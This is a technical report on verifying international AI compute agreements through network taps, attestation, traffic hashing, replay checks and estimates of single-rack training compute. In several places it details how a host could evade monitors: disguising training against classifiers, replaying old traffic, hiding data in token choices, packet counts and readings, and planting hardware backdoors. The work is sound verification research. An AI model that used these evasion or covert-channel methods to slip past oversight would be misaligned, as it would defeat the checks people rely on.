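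Hackers linked to China have gone further and modified router firmware without being detected. NSA's *People's Republic of China-Linked Cyber Actors Hide in Router Firmware* (2023), a joint advisory with other American and Japanese agencies, identifies the group as BlackTech. According to the advisory, as quoted in Security Affairs' *China-linked APT BlackTech was spotted hiding in Cisco router firmware*, the group broke into foreign subsidiaries, took over routers at the edge of their networks and often altered the firmware to hide its activity as it moved toward headquarters in Japan and the United States.

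A more recent case involves firewalls, which filter traffic where a network meets the internet. On 23 April 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its British counterpart published an analysis of FIRESTARTER, which CISA (2026) describes as a persistent backdoor in Cisco security devices. National Law Review's *CISA Warning* (2026) reports that it survives software updates and ordinary restarts. The Stack's *Firestarter backdoor used for persistence on Cisco boxes in widespread campaign* reports that unplugging a device removes it, and that CISA had seen it successfully installed on only one type of device. Cisco's researchers attribute it to a group they also hold responsible for a 2024 espionage campaign.

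These accounts show that capable attackers can run their own software on network equipment and keep it there through normal maintenance, though none shows an attacker falsifying byte counts. A host would find this easier because it has the administrator's password and can take a switch to a laboratory. According to CyberScoop, CISA discovered FIRESTARTER on a federal agency's firewall after continuous monitoring of the network turned up suspicious connections. An independent tap would likewise let a treaty verifier look for altered devices by examining their traffic.

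### What secure boot and attestation prove

Secure boot is one of two defences that chip makers offer against altered firmware. The device contains its manufacturer's public key and, when it starts, uses the key to check the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of software. That software then checks the next piece, and so on. The device does not run any piece whose signature is wrong.

Remote attestation lets a remote verifier check what software a device loaded. At each stage of startup, the device hashes the next piece of software and stores the hash in a protected part of a chip. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the stored hashes, using a key that should never leave the chip. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of the approved software. The random number prevents the host from reusing a report made before it changed anything.

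A valid report proves that a chip with the right key recorded the approved software at startup. That software may still contain a flaw that the host can exploit, or someone may have altered the program in memory after it started, which startup hashes can't show. The Stack describes memory analysis as the only real way to spot FIRESTARTER on an affected device. The report also doesn't show whether the chip that signed it is in the switch that carries the traffic. A host could keep an unmodified switch elsewhere to answer the verifier's requests, so inspectors would have to match each key to a device and each device to its cables.

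A more basic problem is that these checks depend on trusting the manufacturer. Anyone with its signing key can approve firmware that undercounts traffic, and secure boot will accept it. A device's attestation key also lets whoever holds it produce valid reports without the device. In a treaty between rivals, the manufacturer is likely to be subject to one of the two governments. The verifier has to trust a company that the host can give orders to if that government is the host's, and the host will suspect a backdoor in its own data center if it is the verifier's. Cankaya doubts that states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone their own.

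Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest two options for their monitor, the host's word or attestation, which is stronger. Attestation would be an improvement if the operator acts without the government's help, because the operator would first have to break the vendor's protections. It also forces a cheating state to involve the vendor or steal a key, so more people would know about the violation. But a verifier that assumes the government and all its companies are working together shouldn't count attestation as an independent measurement.

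### Protecting the records of the verifier's own taps

The verifier therefore needs at least some devices of its own, but these are also in the host's building. Cankaya's note on taps covers attacks on a tap's output, hardware, software and supply chain. The table lists the main attacks from the verifier's point of view.

| Attack | Defence | How the attack shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
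| Dropping records | Numbered records, sent at fixed intervals | A gap in the numbers, or silence | The host blames a power cut |
| Forging records | A signature made inside the tap | An invalid signature | The host extracts the key |
| Sending old records again | A signed number in each record | A number appears twice | The host extracts the key |
| Blocking the light | A sensor for brightness | The signal fades or stops | The host feeds in a false signal |
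| Swapping the tap | Guards and cameras from factory to rack | A missing or unknown key, a break in the footage | A swap before the guarding began |
| Altering its chips | Simple fixed logic, several suppliers | Two taps on one link disagree | All suppliers share the flaw |

Dropped records are the easiest to notice. Cankaya suggests that each tap also sign a running summary of its records, so that the host can't remove one on the way to the verifier without contradicting the summary. To use a link secretly, the host would have to make the tap, or something that passes for it, keep producing believable records, and not just disable the tap.

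Real outages weaken this defence. A passive splitter keeps passing traffic when the recorder behind it loses power, so the host could blame a fault and use the link unrecorded. An active tap stops the traffic when it fails. That is safer for the verifier but expensive for an honest host, because a failure at a pod's only outside connection stops all its paid work. Active taps therefore need backup hardware, and the verifier should probably limit the hours of outage allowed on each link with a passive splitter.

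A false light signal is harder to deal with. If the host cuts the fibre between the splitter and the recorder and connects its own laser at the right brightness, the recorder will compute correct hashes of false data and sign them. The signature only shows that the tap recorded what it received. Cankaya assumes that every tap's cabling is under continuous surveillance. Putting the splitter and the recorder in one guarded box, with no accessible fibre between them, would help. Seals alone are not enough, because the verifier can't know everything a rival state can do to them.

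In the April note on taps, the tap timestamps each record. The later system overview removes the timestamp because a tap could hide information in the timestamp's last digits. Instead, both sides note when each record arrives.

### Which fingerprint, and how fast

A tap's record of network traffic is only as trustworthy as the fingerprint used to check it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of the part of a tap that computes this fingerprint and explains why ordinary network checksums are inadequate. They are meant to catch accidental errors, and anyone who knows the formula can change a message and adjust a few spare characters to restore the checksum. In the paper's example, an order to transfer 1,000 and another to transfer 9,000 have the same checksum. A cryptographic hash makes such a substitution impractical.

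The fingerprint also has to be long enough. A 400 Gbit/s link can carry up to 595 million packets per second if they are as small as possible. With N possible fingerprints, the expected number of records before two different packets share one by chance is

√(πN/2)

For 64-bit fingerprints this is about 5.4 billion records, which the link could produce in nine seconds. For 128-bit fingerprints it would take more than 1,200 years. A host that deliberately searches for matching pairs relies far less on luck, because it can search in its own laboratory for as long as it likes. A hash function without a secret key should therefore produce 256-bit fingerprints.

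Some of the functions that Amodo Design tested use a secret key. Without the key, the host can't forge records, but it also can't recompute them to check the tap, which Cankaya's proposal for mutual checking requires. A public hash with a separate signature avoids this conflict because the host can recompute the hash and check the signature, but only the tap can sign. The signature method should allow only one valid signature per record, since otherwise a malicious tap could hide a message in its choice of signature.

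The record is complete only if the recorder keeps up with the traffic. In Amodo Design's tests on a 32-core server, the keyed functions kept up at close to 400 Gbit/s with packets of 1,500 bytes. BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash that needs no key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. With the smallest packets, none of the functions kept up, and the server failed to record some packets. Transfers in AI clusters mostly use large packets, which is encouraging. However, the host chooses the packet size, and a burst of tiny packets could make such a recorder miss whatever was sent with them.

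A tap should therefore count packets as they arrive, count them again as it hashes them, and raise an alarm when the two counts differ. Better still, it should be able to handle the worst case. Cankaya calculates that 12 copies of a standard hash circuit in parallel could process 400 Gbit/s. Together with the logic for reading packet headers, they would fill less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Such a tap needs no operating system and exposes very little to attack compared with a general-purpose server. But Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic this way, and Amodo Design has left its own FPGA version for future work.

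### How the host can check a tap without controlling it

The host will not accept a rival's device on its cables unless it can confirm that the device sends out only the agreed hashes. The solution, which Cankaya calls "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, uses the same glass splitters as the taps.

The tap sends its hashes to the verifier over a fibre, and a splitter on that fibre gives the host a copy of every bit. The host computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares the two sets. If the tap has hidden part of the host's model weights in its output, the hashes won't match. An optical isolator on the host's branch stops the host from sending anything back, so the host can read the tap's reports but can't change them.

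A malicious tap could still send correct hashes while hiding a message in their exact timing or in the colour of the light. To prevent this, Cankaya's system overview routes the signal through the host's equipment, which converts it from optical to electrical and back, then forwards the bits in batches or at random intervals. Because the host could alter the bits before forwarding them, a second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original. Each side gets a copy of the other's output, and the only parts both must trust are pieces of glass that inspectors can examine under a microscope.

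A tap can still leak a little information to the verifier through deliberate errors. If it sends a wrong hash, the host notices, but the verifier has already learned something. Cankaya puts this leak at one bit per fault and proposes a limit on how many faults the parties tolerate. The leak can be larger, because the choice of which hash to corrupt also carries information. Among a million hashes a day, that choice conveys about 20 bits. One fault a day would be too slow to steal a model, but it would leak a 256-bit encryption key in 13 days if the tap ever had access to one. The limit should therefore be a few faults over the life of the device, which requires very reliable hardware.

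The same principle can apply inside the device. In the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, each side contributes a processor that it alone trusts, and both processors check the result. A false result gets through only if both fail in the same way. Either side can also halt the process by disagreeing, and Cankaya lists as an open question how to build an alarm for such disagreements that a state couldn't suppress. The checks are most useful when the processors really differ. One earlier prototype of this approach ran 30 identical cores on a single chip, so one design flaw could have affected all of them. The gateway has so far run only as a Python simulation, although all its components exist.

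### The case against trusting any chip

Sceptics have a strong argument against using any complex electronics for treaty monitoring, whoever supplies them. Cankaya quotes a review which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Inspectors can't run every possible test, so a chip could pass all of theirs and still contain a hidden function that responds only to one particular input.

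Inspecting a chip's circuits can also miss tampering. Researchers have built a hidden backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon in parts of a chip. The change adds no circuits and leaves the layout as it was, and it would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope. A tap's task is simple, but its receiver needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn fast pulses of light into bits. Cankaya expects that securing the supply of such processors takes years, even for a state that only has to satisfy itself.

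Splitters and mutual checks remove the need for a chip that both sides trust, which three decades of work on nuclear treaties failed to produce beyond very simple designs. But the verifier still needs chips that it can trust, and the host has an unusual advantage in attacking them because it chooses all the traffic that the tap receives. If the host's agents had planted a hidden function in one of these chips somewhere in the supply chain, the host could send the trigger over the monitored cable at any time.

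A state can reduce that risk without eliminating it. The German company Infodas builds a network card for classified systems around an FPGA. It configures the FPGA in a secure facility after the chip has left the factory, so the chip maker can't easily build in a backdoor aimed at the chip's final function. Germany's information security authority has approved the card for use up to NATO's SECRET level. The approval shows that a state can come to trust a fairly complex network device for its own purposes, but not that the device would stay secure in a building run by an adversary.

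For the most important links, the verifier could use two recorders from unrelated suppliers and compare their hashes, since a hidden function in one would cause a mismatch. It could also remove taps at random and take them apart in its own laboratory. Both measures work better at the edge of the building than inside it, because the edge has few links and a second recorder for each is affordable. On the scale-out fabric, two recorders would have to share the roughly 10% of the light that a splitter diverts. Cankaya expects a sensitive type of receiver to have a comfortable margin with 10% and still work with 5%, so sharing looks feasible but leaves less room for other losses.

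## Detecting decoy traffic and messages hidden in declared traffic

An accurate tap shows what crossed a link but not what the traffic was for, so a host that can't avoid the taps can still try to deceive the verifier through the traffic. It could add filler that makes a forbidden workload look like an ordinary one. It could record traffic from honest work and replay it later, so that chips doing secret work appear to be doing declared work. It could also do the declared work properly and hide a message in the results.

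### What volume and timing can show

Filler only adds traffic, so it can't bring a host under a cap or alarm threshold, but it can defeat a monitor that looks for patterns. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, low-communication training showed up as bursts of 150–200 MB/s on an otherwise quiet link. If the host filled the gaps with meaningless data, the link would carry a steady 200 MB/s, which could pass for traffic between two pods serving one model together. Replayed recordings of old traffic are even harder to recognise by their statistics, because their volume, packet sizes and timing all come from real work.

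Researchers have tested how well such statistics work against deliberate disguise, although they used measurements from chips instead of network traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) on nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves every second, including power, temperature and PCIe traffic. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across all their workloads.

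They then tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, playing both attacker and defender. New disguises often worked at first. A classifier trained only on honest workloads caught between 6% and 96% of the first round's disguised training, depending on the method. Once examples of a disguise were added to its training data, the classifier caught every case of that disguise. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the classifier, and one program ran training only while the copy rated its activity as unlikely to be training. The tactics in this round escaped the previous classifier up to 94% of the time. After the defender retrained it on some of these tactics, the classifier caught 43–87% of the ones left out of its training data.

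Like the attacker in that last round, a host state can build its own classifiers and rehearse in private. A training run that lasts months gives the verifier many chances to detect it, but these aren't independent, since a disguise that works once will probably work again. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second readings from other work. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs used honestly would set off about 6,000 false alarms every 30 seconds, so the verifier would have to combine readings over long periods.

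The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, because communication between the chips gave it another pattern to recognise. These tests used at most eight GPUs in one server.

All these results assume the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari note that a host that controls the software could return forged values or replay readings from permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recording the current 10 million times a second. Their classifier used five seconds of data to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

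Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, two of which mixed training with decoy inference. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, LoRA mixed with decoy inference. Adding a rule based on a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. The study covered only one GPU, and a verifier would have to install and guard a probe on every chip it monitored. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies the idea to a whole data center, using simulated readings from an external power meter.

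Statistics like these can make concealment harder and help the verifier decide where to look first, but the verifier has to check the content of the traffic to establish that a link carried declared work.

### From a hash to a replayed computation

The check starts at the tap, which collects packets into groups and sends the verifier one hash for each group. A group can contain the end of one answer and the start of the next. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each group has 150 one-token packets, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40.

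The host stores the data and keeps a manifest, a list that links each hash to the prompts and answers behind it. The host should commit to this list in advance, so that it can't change its account after learning which hashes the verifier picked.

If the verifier challenges the first hash, the host has to supply both prompts, their answers and a description of how it ran the model. In Cankaya's system overview, this material goes into the isolated environment, where each side has a computer it trusts. These computers reassemble the packets, check them against the hash and pass the prompts to a faster machine, which runs the declared model again. The faster machine never receives the recorded answers, so even if someone has tampered with it, it can't fake a match by copying them. The trusted computers compare the new answers with the recorded ones and release a verdict only if both computers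 agree.

If every packet gets its own hash, a data center with 100,000 GPUs could produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year, but if one hash covers a whole month, a single challenge would mean recomputing a month of work. Very small groups of packets could also expose the host's secrets. A packet that holds one token in a standard wrapper has only about 200,000 possible contents, so the verifier could hash them all and find the match. Hashing packets in groups of 100 removes that risk.

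The host also has to store what it sent. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, this comes to about 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs. They price the hard drives at €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost.

### How many challenges the verifier needs

In the sampling example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of catching a host that falsifies 0.1% of its records. At 150 tokens per record, the replays cover 480,000 tokens, which one GPU could generate in four minutes at the 2,000 tokens per second they assume, not counting the time to read the prompts.

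A limit of 0.1% could still allow a lot of secret traffic. A data center with 200,000 GPUs could produce 400 million tokens per second, so a host that falsified only 0.001% of its records could send out 4,000 secret tokens per second. The 3,200 challenges would have only a 3% chance of catching it. To reach 96%, the verifier would need 320,000 challenges. If replay runs at normal speed, these would take nearly seven hours on one GPU, which is very little computing time for a site of this size.

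Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the isolated environment, because they let the host prove that a computation is correct without revealing the data. But they are much slower. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take one GPU about 30 days. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet reproduce a real GPU's rounding errors.

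The table compares the three checks.

| Deception | Volume and timing | Hash and stored data | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filler | Can pass | Passes | Fails, because no declared computation produces it |
| Old recording | Passes | Passes, unless the verifier notices the repetition | Fails if the prompts or random seeds have changed |
| Message hidden in real output | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless the changes look like rounding errors |

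### Why a decoy uses chip time

Random filler passes the hash check because the host can store it like any other data. To pass a replay, decoy traffic has to be the correct output of a declared computation, and the simplest way to get that output is to run the computation. The chips then spend that time on the decoy instead of on secret work.

A host could free its chips for other work by having its own agents resend old prompts and replying with saved answers. A replay would confirm these answers because they were correct the first time. The verifier could search the challenged records for repeated prompts, but a more reliable defence would be to make each answer depend on something new. Models usually generate text partly at random, using a number called a seed. If the host and verifier generated a fresh seed together for each request, a saved answer would no longer be correct. This would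 not work for requests that turn the randomness off.

Old recordings of training traffic are easier to expose because gradients depend on the current weights, which change at every step. A recording from step 1,000 therefore does not match step 2,000 of the same run.

The host could also produce its declared answers with a compressed copy of the model, which needs less computing power. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) introduces a test for such substitutions, which distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. The test also takes little computing power, because a model can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

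A host could also hide undeclared requests among declared ones. GPUs process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding errors. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes using these errors as a fingerprint to reveal undeclared requests. But changing the batch size left the results identical when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. When it was writing answers, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, also gave the same result. A host could hide extra requests in those cases, so the verifier can't rely on rounding errors alone.

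Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful replays would show that the host had no time or spare chips for hidden work. That conclusion also requires knowing how much work the chips could have done in total, which traffic records don't show.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Messages hidden in declared traffic need a different defence from decoy traffic, because the traffic that carries them comes from real work. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to remove as many places to hide messages as possible at the edge of the data center. It sits just inside the point where the data center decrypts traffic from the internet, so it handles readable data. A large site might need many devices, perhaps one for each pod.

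The gateway contains an active warden, a device that rewrites the parts of a message that the sender could have chosen freely. Packet headers have many such parts. For example, a customer's computer can open a connection from port 5000 or port 5001, and the choice conveys one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 MB a day. When the data center opens the connection, it normally has about 28,000 ports to choose from, so its choice can convey nearly 15 bits. At the same connection rate, this would leak about 15 kbit/s, three times the 5 kbit/s limit from MIRI's calculations.

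The warden replaces the port with a random number and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program. It does the same with the numbers that mark the start of a connection, and it sets unused padding to zero. The random numbers must be unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess them might hijack a connection.

Both sides contribute to each random number through the coin-flip protocol, because either side could hide messages in numbers it chose alone. They prepare long lists of these numbers in advance, and the warden uses them in a fixed order. Both sides watch the warden's output through glass splitters to confirm that it used the right numbers.

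Next, the gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which erases any message encoded in the gaps between them. The number of packets can still carry information. On a 100 Gbit/s link, a 10-millisecond window fits up to 625,000 small packets, so the choice of how many to send conveys about 19 bits per window, or 1.9 kbit/s. The order in which the host mixes packets from different connections could carry much more. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix both the order and the number of packets that each connection sends per window. The host could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

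The gateway also hashes the contents of the packets. The hash leaves out the headers, so the warden's changes do not affect later checks.

The gateway simulation handled only about 39 Mbit/s, far below the speed of a real link. NetWarden, a system from Rice University, did similar rewriting at 100 Gbit/s on a reprogrammed commercial switch, but it was designed for settings where only one party has to trust the device. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built an active warden directly into an FPGA's circuits, which would make it harder to attack.

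### Hashing small packets

Amodo Design's benchmark suggests that edge traffic is hard to hash in software. The server kept up with 1,500-byte packets, but with 512-byte packets it fell behind whichever hash function it used. Packets at the edge could be even smaller, because chatbots often send each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of text.

Receiving each packet and preparing to hash it slowed the server more than calculating the hash did. With the data already in memory, the fastest hash function exceeded 400 Gbit/s at every packet size. Running more worker programs than the processor had cores made the results worse for small packets.

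Amodo Design also tested an Nvidia BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. Its dedicated encryption circuit levelled off at about 162 Gbit/s for all packet sizes, because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. Its 16 general-purpose cores could not reach 400 Gbit/s either.

At the edge, the verifier could divide the few links among several servers, or the operator could put up to seven 200-byte messages in each packet. Neither is practical for the tens of thousands of links inside the building, where Amodo Design expects some verification plans to need FPGAs or custom chips.

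### What can still leak in a model's answers

The warden rewrites headers, but it can't freely rewrite the answers that customers pay for, so the verifier has to check those answers by replaying the computation. Any tolerance for rounding errors in that check leaves room for a hidden message.

Karvonen and colleagues measure how far an answer departs from its replay. To choose the next token, a model gives every candidate i a score ℓ. The software then adds random noise g from the seed, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the candidate with the highest total:

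z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i)

The host and verifier use the same seed, so they get the same noise, and only rounding can make their totals differ. If they pick different tokens, the verifier calculates

D = z(verifier's token) − z(host's token)

A small D means the two candidate tokens were nearly tied, so an innocent rounding error could have decided between them, but a large D needs another explanation. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages D over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest machines produce. That range is wider if the host may use several types of GPU, which also gives a dishonest host more room to hide messages.

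A host could hide a message by choosing between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at 0.1 bit per token, based on results from Roy Rinberg and others, who found that a host could hide data at less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum rate. That maximum is about 17 bits per token for the model they tested, so the limit before rounding is 0.086 bit per token. The match rate in *DiFR* suggests a similar figure. If a host could change any 2% of the tokens, its choice of which ones to change would convey about 0.14 bit per token.

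With 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, the calculation is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At 40 Mbit/s, sending a 1 TB model (8 trillion bits) would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. With the unrounded figure of 0.086, it would take 2.7 days. Without replay, a host that could use all 17 bits would need only 20 minutes.

This worst case assumes that every GPU serves customers at full speed and that the host exploits every answer. But the host would not need accomplices among its customers, since the answers pass through its own equipment just outside the gateway. Even 1% of this capacity would give it 400 kbit/s, enough for 25,000 secret tokens per second at 16 bits each.

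Faked hardware failures would leak far less. If each of the roughly 96 failures a day at a 200,000-GPU site cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the point where the answer stops can convey 13 bits, or about 1.2 kbit a day in total. The host could also choose which answer to interrupt. A site at full capacity would produce over 4 billion answers of this length a day, so that choice could add about 32 bits per failure and raise the total to around 4 kbit a day, equivalent to only a few hundred tokens.

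| Hiding place | Worst-case capacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly tied tokens | 40 Mbit/s | Exact replay |
| Number of packets per window | 1.9 kbit/s per 100 Gbit/s link | A fixed number for each connection |
| Faked failures | 1–4 kbit a day | Checks for unusual failure rates |
| Temperatures and other readings | Depends on detail and frequency | Rounded values, fewer reports |

Replay cannot predict machine readings, so a host could hide data in them. If 200,000 GPUs each reported a temperature every second and two bits of each reading were unpredictable, the reports could carry 400 kbit/s of hidden data. Hourly reports would cut this to about 110 bit/s. In the April note on taps, Cankaya guessed that measures like this could limit hidden communication at the edge to around 100 bit/s. That would also require the verifier to replay the answers exactly.

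### Making replay exact

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip, the software and the size of the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and gave 80 different answers.

Cankaya found that most of this variation is predictable. On ordinary inference software, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. Only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, so it is the only extra number the host would have to log for each pass through the model. A few routines for compressed models were exceptions because they add the results of parallel calculations in whatever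 order the calculations finish.

The verifier doesn't need the same hardware either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and tested it on a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. The program is a proof of concept and hasn't been optimised for speed, so the earlier estimate of seven GPU-hours for 320,000 challenges doesn't apply to it. A verifier could instead use GPUs it doesn't trust, as long as they never receive the recorded answers.

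Other developers have made the results independent of batch size. An early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced output by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports very little loss from the version in its V4 models. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) goes further by replacing the usual arithmetic with whole numbers, which give the same result in any order. In one test, a model that outlines objects in images produced the same mask as its conventional counterpart in all 65,536 pixels. The paper compares the system's speed only with that of its own slow version, so the results do not show how much speed a commercial service would lose.

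Exact replay would close the 40 Mbit/s channel only if the host also lost control over the remaining choices, such as seeds and batch size. A host that picked its own seeds could try many of them until an answer contained the right message, which is another reason to generate seeds jointly. It could also vary the batch size to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs, then log the true size so that the replay still matches. Software that gives the same result for every batch size would prevent this, while logging alone would not.

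These tests all concern inference. A verifier that accepts close matches in training traffic could miss much more hidden data. If it ignored differences in the last bit of every 16-bit number, a 400 Gbit/s link could carry up to 25 Gbit/s of hidden data. The data would stay inside the building, but groups of chips could use this channel to communicate during secret training.

Even an exact match does not prove that an answer contains no hidden message. A host could train its declared model to respond to certain prompts with a coded message, and the replay would reproduce it exactly. The verifier would have to examine the model and its answers for signs of such coding. Cankaya suggests AI inspectors that read the data inside the isolated environment and report only a verdict, but lists their resistance to manipulation as an open problem.

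### Encrypted traffic

A tap can hash encrypted traffic, but a replay needs the unencrypted data. With ordinary encryption, the host holds the keys, so it can save them and hand them to the isolated environment once the connection has closed and they no longer protect anything in use. A host that chose its keys freely could hide a message in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys with the coin-flip protocol too.

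Challenging a host to reveal its encryption keys does not work with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that hide data even from the machine's owner. These environments create temporary keys and never release them. After the connection ends, neither the host nor the manufacturer can recover the keys, so an honest host could be unable to answer the challenge.

In April 2026, Cankaya described encrypted links between chips as the exception inside AI data centers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's and AMD's accelerators did not encrypt these links. Nvidia was moving towards encryption across its processors and NVLink, but Cankaya expected a fast, complete version to require at least its Rubin generation of chips.

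The simplest solution is to leave the tapped links unencrypted. Customers would lose the hardware's protection against a dishonest operator, although taps on every exit would make it harder for that operator to steal their data unnoticed. The verifier's checks could instead run inside the protected area, but then both states would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. An active tap could also decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, but this would add complexity and some delay.

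Whichever method the treaty adopts, the host should have to show that it can decrypt a link's traffic before using the link. After that, the verifier should treat a missing key as a failed challenge, just as it would treat missing data. Otherwise the host could encrypt whatever it wanted to hide and blame the hardware for the missing key.

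## Accounting for computation inside tightly coupled accelerator groups

A verifier can check the content of traffic only if a tap captures it. A job that fits inside one scale-up domain may send hardly anything past the taps, because the chips there communicate over their own interconnect. Optical splitters do not work on the copper in Nvidia's racks, and the two-way fibres in Google's TPU pods leave too little light for them. To evade the taps, the host only has to schedule the secret job on a single rack or pod, as operators routinely do with legitimate jobs.

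Cankaya considers this arguably the worst case for the verifier. He writes that Nvidia's NVL576 could train what counts as a frontier model today "in a single rack". Whether that claim holds depends on how many chips one domain contains and how much work they can do in the time available.

### Domains on sale and domains announced

Nvidia's product names are a poor guide to size because the company has changed what it counts. It first called its newest rack the Vera Rubin NVL144, then renamed it NVL72. The rack has 72 GPUs, each with two main pieces of silicon (dies), and the old name counted the dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that shipments are beginning.

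NVL576 has changed more. In 2025, Nvidia planned it as a single 600-kilowatt rack for the second half of 2027 (Data Center Dynamics, *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*). The number in the name referred to dies, with four in each of 144 GPUs (heise online, *Kyber Rack*, 2026). NVL576 became a system of several racks at Nvidia's conference in March 2026, according to the analyst firm SemiAnalysis (2026). 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese-language account of the firm's reporting, describes eight racks with copper links inside each and optical links between them.

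SemiAnalysis expects the 144-GPU rack, now called Kyber NVL144, to be delayed to 2028 because of problems with a large circuit board inside it (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denies that its plans have changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). 龙 adds that, according to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia has cancelled the four-die GPU and kept a two-die version with about half the performance.

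| System | Chips in one domain | Links | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | Copper | On sale |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Copper | First shipments in 2026 |
| Nvidia Kyber NVL144 | 144 | Copper, through a circuit board | Announced, date disputed |
| Nvidia NVL576 | 576 | Copper in each of eight racks, fibre between them | Announced |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | Copper in racks of 64, fibre between them | In use |
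| AMD Helios | 72 | Copper | Announced for the second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | Mostly fibre | In use |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | Mostly fibre | Announced for late 2026 |

### How much training one domain could do

The total number of operations in a training run is

chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the software achieves. Meta reported about 40% for its Llama 3.1 training run, and the figures here use the same value. Peak speeds are for 8-bit numbers, in exaflops (10^18 operations per second). For an Ironwood pod, with chips that Google rates at 4.6 × 10^15 operations per second, 180 days of training comes to

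9,216 × 4.6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 15,552,000 = 2.6 × 10^26

Data Center Dynamics reports 5 exaflops for the original one-rack NVL576 and cites Nvidia's claim that this is a 14-fold improvement over the GB300 NVL72. Together, these figures imply about 0.36 exaflops for the GB300 NVL72. Nvidia has announced about 1.2 exaflops for the Vera Rubin rack.

| System | Peak speed, exaflops | Operations in 30 days | Operations in 180 days |
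|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 0.36 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1.2 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| NVL576 as one rack (2025 plan) | 5 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Ironwood pod | 42.5 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |

In 180 days, the planned NVL576 rack would have passed the estimated training compute of GPT-4 (2023), about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and come close to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta published for Llama 3.1 (2024). The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the rack would need almost eight years to match. The leading models of late 2026 probably took more. Cankaya's claim therefore holds for the leading models of two or three years ago, but not for today's.

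Nvidia has also dropped that version of the rack. A Kyber rack with two-die GPUs would run at about half the planned speed. The eight-rack NVL576 would have four times as many GPUs as the planned rack, each half as fast, so it would be about twice as fast overall and could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 180 days.

Better training methods could still make the claim true. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the sixteenfold gap between the planned rack and Grok 4 would close in about two and a half years. Training with 4-bit numbers, if it became practical at this scale, could raise the totals further.

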